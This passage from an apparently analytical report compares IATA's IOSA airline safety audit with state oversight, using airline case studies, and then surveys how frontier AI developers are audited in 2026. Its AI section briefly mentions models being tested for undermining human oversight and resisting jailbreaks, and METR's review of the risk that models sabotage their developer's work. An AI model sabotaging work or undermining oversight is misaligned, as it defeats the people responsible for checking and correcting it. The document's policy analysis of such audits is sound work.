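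The main assumption would be that, without the deadline, both groups would have followed the same trend. Researchers could check this by comparing the groups' trends in the years before 2006. They would also have to decide when to start counting the effect, since much of the benefit may come while an airline is preparing for its first audit. If they counted that period as "before", they would underestimate the effect.

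Researchers could also study national mandates. Egypt's airlines could not choose whether to take the audit once the country required it in 2006, so researchers could compare them with airlines in similar countries that had no mandate. But Egypt has few airlines, and a government that mandates the audit may be tightening its own inspections at the same time. Combining several countries with different start dates would help with both problems.

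Researchers could not easily measure the audit's effect by comparing airlines just above and just below a threshold, a method economists often use to study rules. The audit has no pass mark, so no airlines narrowly failed it. It has a minimum aircraft weight of 5,700 kilograms, but IATA's accident data start at the same weight and so do not cover the airlines just below it.

It will also be hard for any study that uses only accidents to get enough data. If the audit prevents one accident in five, researchers would need about 300 accidents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Registered airlines have had about 24 accidents a year since 2021, so collecting 300 would take more than 12 years.

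Researchers could get answers sooner by studying more frequent events that often precede accidents, such as unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or badly aligned. Flight recorders capture these automatically, so researchers would not have to rely on crews to report them. Results from government inspectors' spot checks of parked aircraft would also be useful, particularly if the inspectors did not know which airlines were on the audit's registry.

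An experiment would give the clearest answer. IATA could randomly choose some registered airlines for an extra unannounced audit and compare their later flight data with those of the rest. Choosing at random would avoid the selection effect, and every airline would still get its normal audit. However, the experiment would measure the effect of stricter auditing, not of the whole programme.

IATA knows how many Findings each airline received and which airlines later had accidents. It could also publish, without naming any airline, whether those with more Findings later had more accidents, after allowing for fleet and region. A clear link would show that the auditors can recognise a dangerous airline, though it would not prove that the audit prevents accidents, since airlines must correct their Findings.

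## Whether the audit strengthens or replaces state oversight

Comparing how IATA's auditors and a government judged the same airline at about the same time is more useful than looking at accident rates, which cannot show whether IOSA leads governments to inspect airlines more or less. Such comparisons are rough because the audit reports are private and the public registry lists only current registrations, so an airline's past status is hard to confirm. A crash at a registered airline does not by itself show that the audit failed, since no audit could prevent every accident.

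### Indonesia and the European decisions of 2009

The European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in June 2007, after several crashes. An Adam Air jet had crashed into the sea on 1 January that year, killing all 102 people on board, and a Garuda jet had crashed at Yogyakarta in March, killing 21. TravelMole's *Garuda, Air Astana given EU blessing* says the EU acted on an ICAO report that criticised Indonesia's safety standards.

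Both Indonesia's airlines and the state were at fault. PRI's *Flying the unfriendly skies* (2009) lists irregular maintenance, poor crew training, missing collision-avoidance equipment and a regulator with little power to punish airlines. IOSA covers maintenance, training and equipment, but not the regulator's powers. The Indonesian government worked through more than 120 problems that the UN and the EU had cited, revoked Adam Air's licence and gave the regulator more power.

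Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, was an IATA member, so it had to be on the registry by the end of 2008. If it met that deadline, it stayed banned for at least six months after passing the audit. The EU removed it and three smaller Indonesian airlines from the banned list in July 2009. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 619/2009* (2009) gives the reasons. Indonesia's regulator had given all four airlines new operating certificates under stricter rules, in Garuda's case after a complete audit. European experts then spent four days in Indonesia checking whether the regulator was inspecting airlines properly and following up on what it found. They visited two of the smaller airlines to test this, but not Garuda.

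The Commission did not mention IOSA in its reasons for clearing Garuda. It cleared the airline because state oversight had improved, but it kept the other 47 Indonesian airlines on the list. The EU cleared the last of them in June 2018, according to *EU Lifts Flight Ban on All Indonesian Airlines* (2018), by Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat.

In August 2010 Giovanni Bisignani, then head of IATA, urged Indonesia to make IOSA a national requirement. Indonesian airlines had had 24 accidents in the previous five years. He argued that the audit would ensure best practice. He also made part of the signal argument, saying the audit would be "a strong signal to the world" that the country's aviation safety was improving.

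The same European regulation deals with three other airlines that had passed IOSA or were legally required to.

TAAG, the national airline of Angola, told European officials that it had passed IOSA in May 2009 and had corrected all its Findings by 29 June. European experts had found problems of their own on a visit in 2008. TAAG had fixed 75 per cent of these when the experts returned in June 2009, and more than 90 per cent by July. But it could not show that it was carrying out flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from each flight, on two of its aircraft types. ICAO requires this for large aircraft, so an IOSA audit should have covered it. Either IATA's auditors missed the gap, or they accepted something the Europeans did not, or TAAG failed to bring the proof to the hearing.

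The Commission let TAAG fly to Lisbon only under very tight conditions, even though the airline had just passed an international safety audit. TAAG could fly there up to ten times a week, using three named aircraft. Angolan inspectors had to check the aircraft before each departure, and Portuguese inspectors had to check it again on arrival.

The Kazakh airline Air Astana passed IOSA in June 2009. An ICAO audit that April had found that Kazakhstan had issued most of its operating certificates without involving a qualified airworthiness inspector. The European Commission banned every other Kazakh airline in July but spared Air Astana. It took into account the airline's plan to correct its faults and the registration of its aircraft in Aruba, whose authority oversaw them. But inspectors in several European countries had found numerous deficiencies on the airline's parked aircraft, so the Commission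 froze its services at their existing level.

EgyptAir is the most awkward case for supporters of national IOSA mandates. Egypt had required all its airlines to undergo IOSA by the end of 2006. Between January 2008 and mid-2009, European inspectors checked EgyptAir's parked aircraft 75 times and recorded 240 findings, 160 of them in the two more serious of three categories. The Commission said the repeated findings raised concerns about "systemic safety deficiencies". It did not ban the airline, but it asked the Egyptian regulator for monthly progress reports and told member states to inspect EgyptAir more often.

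| Airline | IOSA status | What European officials found | Decision in July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garuda | Probably registered by the end of 2008 | The Indonesian regulator now oversaw it adequately | Ban lifted |
| TAAG | Passed in May 2009 | Most problems fixed, but no proof of flight data monitoring on two aircraft types | Ten flights a week, to Lisbon only |
| Air Astana | Passed in June 2009 | Numerous deficiencies on parked aircraft | Services frozen at existing level |
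| EgyptAir | Required by Egypt since 2006 | 240 findings in 75 inspections | No ban, but closer surveillance |

The EgyptAir count does not show that the airline was worse than average, because there is no comparable figure for unregistered airlines. Inspecting a parked aircraft also differs from auditing an airline's management. A worn tyre may be one mechanic's oversight, but if the same faults keep appearing, the airline's system for finding and fixing them is probably weak, and IOSA is supposed to test that system.

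The Commission mentioned the audit only for TAAG, and even there did not treat it as decisive. This is good evidence that European officials did not substitute IOSA for their own judgement. It also suggests that IOSA added little to their work, since they seem to have learned what they needed from their own inspections and from the home regulators.

Air Astana's treatment fits the signal view. Kazakhstan had a very weak regulator, and Air Astana, the one airline there known to have passed IOSA, was also the only one the EU did not ban. A foreign airline that used the IOSA registry to choose a partner there would have chosen the right one.

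### Africa after the Abuja targets

African governments did not keep their 2012 promise to get every airline on the continent registered. Between 2019 and 2023, the region had enough unregistered airlines for IATA to calculate a separate accident rate for them. IATA's safety report for 2025 says its regional staff are still encouraging African airlines to take the audit and African states to sign agreements recognising it. Nigeria, where ministers made the 2012 promise, signed a revised agreement in 2025.

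State oversight also remains weak in much of the continent. ICAO's 2024 scores alone can't show whether oversight had improved since 2012, or whether it improved faster in countries whose airlines joined the registry.

Accident figures are not much more helpful. IATA reports that the rate for African airlines fell from 12.13 accidents per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, while their fatality risk rose from zero to 2.19. Africa has few flights, so one or two crashes can change these figures a lot. A fair test would also need to account for the worldwide trend, since the global accident rate fell by almost two-thirds between 2005 and 2025.

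Even if every airline were registered, many of Africa's hazards would remain. IATA's list for the region includes poor airfield management, disabled aircraft left where they stopped, too little rescue and firefighting cover, and unreliable radio contact between pilots and controllers. Airlines can train crews to cope with these problems, but only governments and airports can fix them.

IATA runs one stopgap for the radio problem. In the airspace of 12 African states, pilots broadcast their positions to one another under an IATA procedure, and IATA is extending it to Ethiopia after several reports of poor communication. This industry scheme stands in for a service the state should provide, but only after the state failed to provide it, and nobody would regard the procedure as a good replacement for air traffic control.

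The African record therefore does not clearly support any of the three views. The targets could have provided a useful test, because they gave dozens of countries the same start date. Researchers would need a list of the airlines registered in each year since 2012, along with each state's oversight score and accidents. They could then check whether oversight improved or stalled in the countries where registration grew most.

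### Pakistan's pilot licences

On 24 June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilot licences were fraudulent. Pilots at Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), the national carrier, held more than half of the 262, according to The Independent (2020), though PIA said 36 of these pilots had already left. Dawn reported that PIA grounded 107 pilots after the government sent it a list.

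On 30 June, EASA suspended PIA's permission to fly to the EU, initially for six months. Britain stopped PIA's flights at once. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Update on Pakistan International Airlines* (2020) explained that the law required the regulator to withdraw the airline's permit until EASA restored its approval. So the British regulator was relying on the judgement of another public regulator, not IATA's.

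PIA was an IATA member and so should have been on the registry in 2020, though its status on the day of the suspension is unconfirmed. If it was registered, the case shows a limit that IATA could not remove by improving its methods. An auditor can check that an airline holds a valid licence for every pilot, but a licence that the state issued improperly will look genuine. Auditors have to trust some of the state's work, so the audit can't make up for a corrupt or careless licensing office.

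An airline could still catch some unqualified pilots through its own training and simulator checks, which IOSA covers. EASA also had complaints beyond the licences. Earlier in June it had summoned PIA to its headquarters to discuss safety shortcomings, and its letter said the airline "persists in failing to demonstrate compliance with the applicable standards". EASA and IATA both draw on ICAO's standards, so some of these shortcomings probably fell within the audit's scope. Only PIA's audit report would show whether IATA's auditors had found them too.

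ICAO audited Pakistan in late 2021 and then lifted its warning about the country's pilot licensing. EASA's director called this an important step but kept EASA's suspension in place, according to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*. EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024, more than four years after imposing it.

According to IATA, EASA uses IOSA in granting the same permission that it took away from PIA. But registration did not protect PIA when EASA had its own doubts about the airline. EASA would not restore the permission on the basis of an ICAO audit, so it was unlikely to do so on the basis of IATA's.

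### Jeju Air

The deadliest accident of 2024 almost certainly involved a registered airline, since IATA says every accident that killed people on board that year involved an airline on the registry. On 29 December, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 from Bangkok landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit an embankment. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board, according to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025).

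In July 2025, investigators had evidence that the Jeju Air pilots shut down the wrong engine after a bird strike, according to *Jeju Air Accident* (Aviación al Día, 2025). In December, *A year on, Jeju Air crash report delayed* (Jin and Ryu, 2025) reported that South Korea's anti-corruption body had found that the concrete structure beyond the runway broke safety standards. A government-commissioned simulation reached a similar conclusion and found that the deaths could have been avoided if the structure had met the standards, according to *South Korea admits Airport Safety Failure Contributed to Jeju Air Crash Fatalities* (Owusuaa, 2026).

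The concrete structure was outside IOSA's scope because airport design is the responsibility of the airport and the state. If the simulation is right, a failure of state oversight at a domestic airport turned a survivable accident into a disaster, and no airline audit could have replaced that oversight.

The engine shutdown is different. IOSA auditors do check how an airline trains its pilots for engine failures, and they watch a simulator session. But two pilots can make a serious mistake under pressure even at an airline with good training. Only Jeju Air's training records and its last audit report could show whether the airline had a wider weakness that the auditors should have caught.

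Relatives of the Jeju Air crash victims questioned the investigation's credibility, and the investigation board missed its one-year deadline for a progress report. Parliament voted 245 to one for an independent inquiry (Ahuja, 2025, *South Korea's parliament launches independent inquiry into Jeju Air crash*). When the government's own airport may be partly to blame, the public needs an investigator who is free to say so, which IOSA does not provide.

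### Air India

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Air India is an IATA member, so it too should have been registered, but its status on that date is also unconfirmed. Its low-cost sister airline, Air India Express, had completed a separate IOSA audit in June 2024, according to PTI's *International Air Transportation Authority completes operational safety audit of Air India Express*.

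According to the findings summarised in The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), the cockpit fuel control switches moved to the cut-off position, and both engines lost power and did not recover in time. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported that by July 2026 investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the unit that houses the thrust controls.

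On 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The captain's father was asking the court for a separate, independent investigation. Until investigators explain why the switches moved, nobody can say whether the cause lay within IOSA's scope. A design fault would be outside that scope, and a pilot's deliberate act would be very hard for any audit to foresee.

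A routine government audit, unrelated to the crash, is more informative than the crash itself. The BBC's *Air India watchdog audit reveals 51 safety violations* reported that India's aviation regulator found 51 violations at the airline in July 2025, seven of them at the most serious level. Dawn's *Air India audit finds 51 safety lapses* listed inadequate training for some pilots, simulators that the regulator had not approved and a poor system for scheduling crews. Air India had also received warnings for forging records, changing engine parts late and flying aircraft without checking the emergency equipment.

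IOSA covers all of these matters. So if Air India was registered, a government found serious faults in areas that IATA's auditors were supposed to check. The auditors may have missed the faults, or they may have recorded them and accepted corrections that didn't last, or the faults may have appeared after their visit.

The regulator's record is also mixed. Five days after the crash, it said its checks on 24 of Air India's 33 Boeing 787s had found the aircraft and their maintenance systems compliant, according to Bloomberg's *India Regulator Finds No Major Safety Issues With Air India 787s* (2025). A broader audit a few weeks later produced the much longer list of faults. As with IATA's move to risk-based audits, the findings depended heavily on the inspection method.

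India's regulator was still inspecting the airline in detail, so the audit had not replaced state oversight in this case. The US Federal Aviation Administration was also due to audit India's safety oversight in the week of 16 November 2026, according to a headline in Business Standard.

### Fewer inspections, or better-aimed ones

None of these cases shows what happened to a regulator's workload after it recognised IOSA. The only well-documented reduction is in airlines' audits of one another. In 2023 IATA estimated that sharing reports and questionnaires had avoided about 15,000 audits, while the programme had carried out just over 4,000. Almost four audits were avoided for each one done, about twice the ratio in 2010. This is the substitution IATA set out to achieve, and it involves audits by partner airlines, not governments.

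If IOSA reduces government oversight anywhere, it is probably in the European Union. EU rules require a national authority to inspect the whole of an airline within 24 months, but the authority can extend this period to as long as 48 months if the airline has a good record. IATA says IOSA can count towards this decision, so a regulator could inspect a registered airline less often at least partly because of an industry audit.

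Whether inspecting registered airlines less is a good thing depends on what happens to the inspection time saved. Suppose an authority has 600 inspector-days a year, and spends 60 on each of six registered airlines and 40 on each of six unregistered ones. It cuts the time spent on each registered airline by a third, to 40 days, which frees 120 days in total. If it gives those days to the unregistered airlines, each gets 60 days, and the audit has strengthened state oversight. If the finance ministry cuts the posts instead, the registered airlines still get 40 days each, but the unregistered airlines gain nothing and the country has 480 inspector-days instead of 600.

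IATA's fact sheets list the regulators that use IOSA but don't include inspection figures from before and after those regulators began using it. They therefore provide no direct evidence that any state cut its inspections because of the audit or moved inspectors to riskier airlines. Either could have happened, since a regulator would have little reason to announce a cut and IATA may not be told when inspectors are moved.

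GAO's criticism of the FAA's code-share reviews comes closest to an official warning about over-reliance, but it mostly concerned audits that airlines had arranged before the US government began accepting IOSA.

There is better evidence that information now flows from state oversight to the industry audit. In 2025 IATA began giving its auditors fuller briefings on regional risks, which include a list of states with an ICAO Significant Safety Concern. An auditor visiting an airline from one of those states can look more closely at the areas its government is neglecting. An audit that complements state oversight should work this way, though IATA has not published results showing that the briefings help auditors find more.

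IATA's analysts judged that inadequate regulatory oversight was a factor in 12 per cent of the 51 accidents in 2025 (about six), and that an inadequate safety management system at the airline was a factor in 16 per cent (about eight). Some accidents may be in both groups.

### What would settle the question

The European cases count against the simplest version of the substitution view, in which a government sees the certificate and stops checking the airline. In 2009, and again with PIA, European officials made their own decisions and restricted or suspended airlines that had passed IOSA or should have. But these were well-funded regulators judging foreign airlines. Substitution is more likely where a poor country's regulator is judging its own largest airline, and the cases provide very little evidence about that. Egypt is the closest example, but it isn't known whether its regulator inspected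 EgyptAir less after the mandate.

The view that the audit complements state oversight is stronger on scope. The Jeju Air and Pakistan cases both involved failures that only a state could have prevented, so the two systems clearly cover different ground. But the evidence includes no example of a regulator that read an IOSA report, learned something new and acted on it. On the present evidence, the audit and state oversight mostly seem to operate in parallel with little contact, which is better than one replacing the other but well short of what IATA and ICAO hope for.

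Most of the records that could settle this question probably exist already. IATA must know when each airline's registration began and ended, and publishing those dates would remove the uncertainty about PIA and Air India. An independent researcher with confidential access to the two airlines' audit reports could compare the Findings with regulators' findings in the same areas. IATA's online platform could also show how often regulators open the reports they are allowed to see.

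Regulators would have to supply the rest, above all the number of inspector-days they spent on each airline each year. Brazil would be a good place to start, because its agreement with IATA is recent enough for a before-and-after comparison. If inspections of registered airlines have since fallen while those of other airlines have risen, the agreement is working as intended. A fall in total inspections, with no other explanation, would suggest that the audit is replacing state oversight. If inspections have not changed for either group and nobody at the regulator has opened an audit report, the agreement has made no difference.

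## Audits of AI developers as they stand in late 2026

No AI developer goes through anything like IOSA, with its recurring inspections against a shared standard and its public list of companies that have passed. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have a trade body and their own safety rules, and outside researchers test some of their models. Governments have begun to require these developers to publish how they manage risk. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would have outside auditors check their safety controls, and they have until 31 December to hire the auditors.

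### A trade body and an exchange of tests

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing in AI to IATA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Under the founding announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to support the forum's work. A company can meet these conditions without letting outsiders inspect anything. The announcement gave no procedure for expelling a member that fell short. The members fund the forum, which publishes research and guidance but does not grade individual companies. IATA was similar before 2006, when its members could still decline the audit.

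In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which is more like an airline auditing its code-share partner. Both published their results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, how often two of Anthropic's Claude models made up facts and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

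Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the interface that paying customers use, with some safeguards relaxed for the tests. Anthropic found two of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its factual tests, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

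This exercise tested products, whereas IOSA examines how a company is run. Neither company looked at the other's security, training methods or management. Each chose its own tests, so there was no common standard. All six models were already available to the public, so a bad result could embarrass a developer but not delay a release.

The accord that President Trump announced in September 2026 relies on hired auditors, although he said of the leading developers, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The 2025 exchange is the clearest example of developers policing each other.

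### What a developer checks for itself

Most safety checking happens inside the companies, and OpenAI's system is among the best documented. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

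OpenAI overhauled these controls in August 2026. It said the original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it now uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI must review a model before its own staff may use it, and again before release.

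These reviews have some advantages over an outside audit. OpenAI's staff can see far more than a visitor could, and they can examine a model before anyone else uses it. The reviews also follow each model through its development, while an IOSA auditor comes for about a week every two years.

OpenAI writes the standard for its safety cases, argues that it has met the standard, and decides whether the argument is good enough. It also chooses most of what the public learns. In an outside audit, someone who does not work for the company judges the evidence and can refuse to sign off. OpenAI's safety cases are closer to the internal audits that airlines carry out between IOSA visits.

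The board committee is a partial exception, since it is separate from management and seems to have used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". This testimony came out during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas IATA's registry routinely shows when an airline's registration is provisional or suspended.

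### Outside reviewers

METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed developers' own risk assessments. In October 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic let METR read material it had removed from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models.

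This review comes closer to an audit than the others described so far, because METR, an independent group, saw confidential evidence and published its own conclusion. But Anthropic wrote the report under review, chose to invite METR, and could have ignored the criticism.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts works from public documents and a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute can grade developers without their consent, which is an advantage over an invited review, but the panel can't check whether companies do what they promise in their documents.

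Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day window in which US security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order did not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

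### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord calls for controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developer intends. The controls should also stop models from hacking into computer systems.

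Each company also promised to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gave the deadlines:

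| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | To adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and to try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying |

The order of these steps is odd, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could check six companies against six different sets of rules, and a partner or customer could not easily compare the results. IATA started with a common manual and then sent auditors to apply it.

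The company chooses the auditor and will presumably pay for the audit, as airlines did when they could pick their own audit firm. The accord does not set qualifications for auditors. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that it should.

None of the dated commitments covers what an auditor may see, requires the company to publish the report, or sets a deadline for the auditor to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

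The companies may still feel some pressure to comply. In October the task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Trump also plans a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

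### Assurance levels and insurance certificates

The most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. AVERI studies and promotes audits but does not carry them out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors get secure access to a company's confidential information so they can verify its claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

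The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on much of what the company tells them. At level 4, they continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

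AVERI's assurance levels would rate how thorough the audit was as well as the company, which IOSA registration does not do. Conventional and risk-based IOSA audits lead to the same registry entry, although auditors find more problems with the risk-based method. However, AVERI's levels have no legal force, and a developer that refuses an audit loses nothing under the proposal.

A commercial certificate for AI agents, called AIUC-1, is already in use. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote the standard, which covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Accredited audit firms check a company's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The company seeking the certificate pays for the audit and testing. The certificate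 lasts a year, with further tests every quarter.

The start-up also arranges insurance for certified agents, so a poor result can affect whether a company gets insurance and at what price. Commercial sanctions of this kind make IOSA registration valuable to airlines. However, AIUC-1 certifies a product that a business sells to other businesses, such as a customer service agent. It does not cover how a frontier developer trains its models or controls them before release. A certified agent may run on a model from a developer that no one has audited, much as an IOSA-registered airline may fly an aircraft whose design the auditors did not check.

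### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside inspection. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code resembles an acceptable means of compliance in aviation, because a developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

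The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that follows it writes a safety framework, assesses each model against the framework, and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must also arrange for independent outside evaluators to test the model and give them adequate access to it. It can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. It has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

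The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These sanctions are much stronger than IATA's, but the code calls for model tests and for developers' reports on how they manage risk, not for a regular outside inspection of the whole company.

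California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

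New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, which it largely follows, it leaves each developer to write its own framework. But it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Governments agree more on published frameworks than on any other part of regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These frameworks would give an auditor something to check, but not a common standard. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document on how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. So even at one company, an auditor checking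 legal compliance might reach a different conclusion from one checking the company's own promises.

### Private verifiers and the federal bills

Another approach is for government to license private organisations to inspect developers. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies, which would have set detailed standards and certified developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. As a reward, a certified developer would have gained some protection if someone sued it over harm its AI had caused. The bill stalled in a state Senate committee that year.

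The non-profit Fathom, which promotes this model, now supports a version of it in Congress. Its head, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a press release on the federal FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases.

That bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

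On 23 July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

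Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in who inspects and against what standard:

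- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent verification organisations would assess developers, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Independent organisations would also do the assessing, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards, before staff use as well as before public release.

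According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. If so, the Act would be less of a change than it seems, because developers already need the government's approval in practice, even though the June executive order did not give officials the power to refuse it.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is the furthest from an industry audit and the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, or about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

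The choice between private and government inspectors depends partly on how many companies there are to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, noted that there are only about five frontier developers. It suggested that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors. IATA, by contrast, has hundreds of airlines to audit.

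Some campaigners would reject an IOSA-style scheme no matter who did the inspecting. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits and for the government, "not AI companies", to set the safety standards (ARI, 2026).

### The schemes beside IOSA

AIUC-1 is the closest to IOSA in design, but it covers individual products rather than developers. Among the arrangements that apply to frontier developers, those with the strongest sanctions are laws or bills.

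| Scheme and status | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSA, in use | IATA | Auditors engaged by IATA | Which airlines are registered | Loss of registration and, for members, of IATA membership |
| Frontier Model Forum, in use | Its members, in general terms | Nobody | Who the members are | No announced penalty |
| OpenAI's internal reviews, in use | OpenAI | Its staff, with board oversight | Mostly what OpenAI chooses to publish | OpenAI can delay or stop a model |
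| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Each tester | The rival developer | Test results | Bad publicity |
| METR and the AI Safety Index, in use | The reviewer, or the developer's own claims | The reviewer | A report or grade | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Each company | An auditor the company hires | No duty to publish the audit | No announced penalty |
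| AVERI's assurance levels, proposed | Existing standards and the company's own claims | Independent auditors | How rigorous the audit was | None |
| AIUC-1, in use for AI agents | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Accredited audit firms | Certification | Loss of the certificate, and possibly dearer insurance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | EU law and the code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission | Summaries, where necessary | Fines, or withdrawal of the model |
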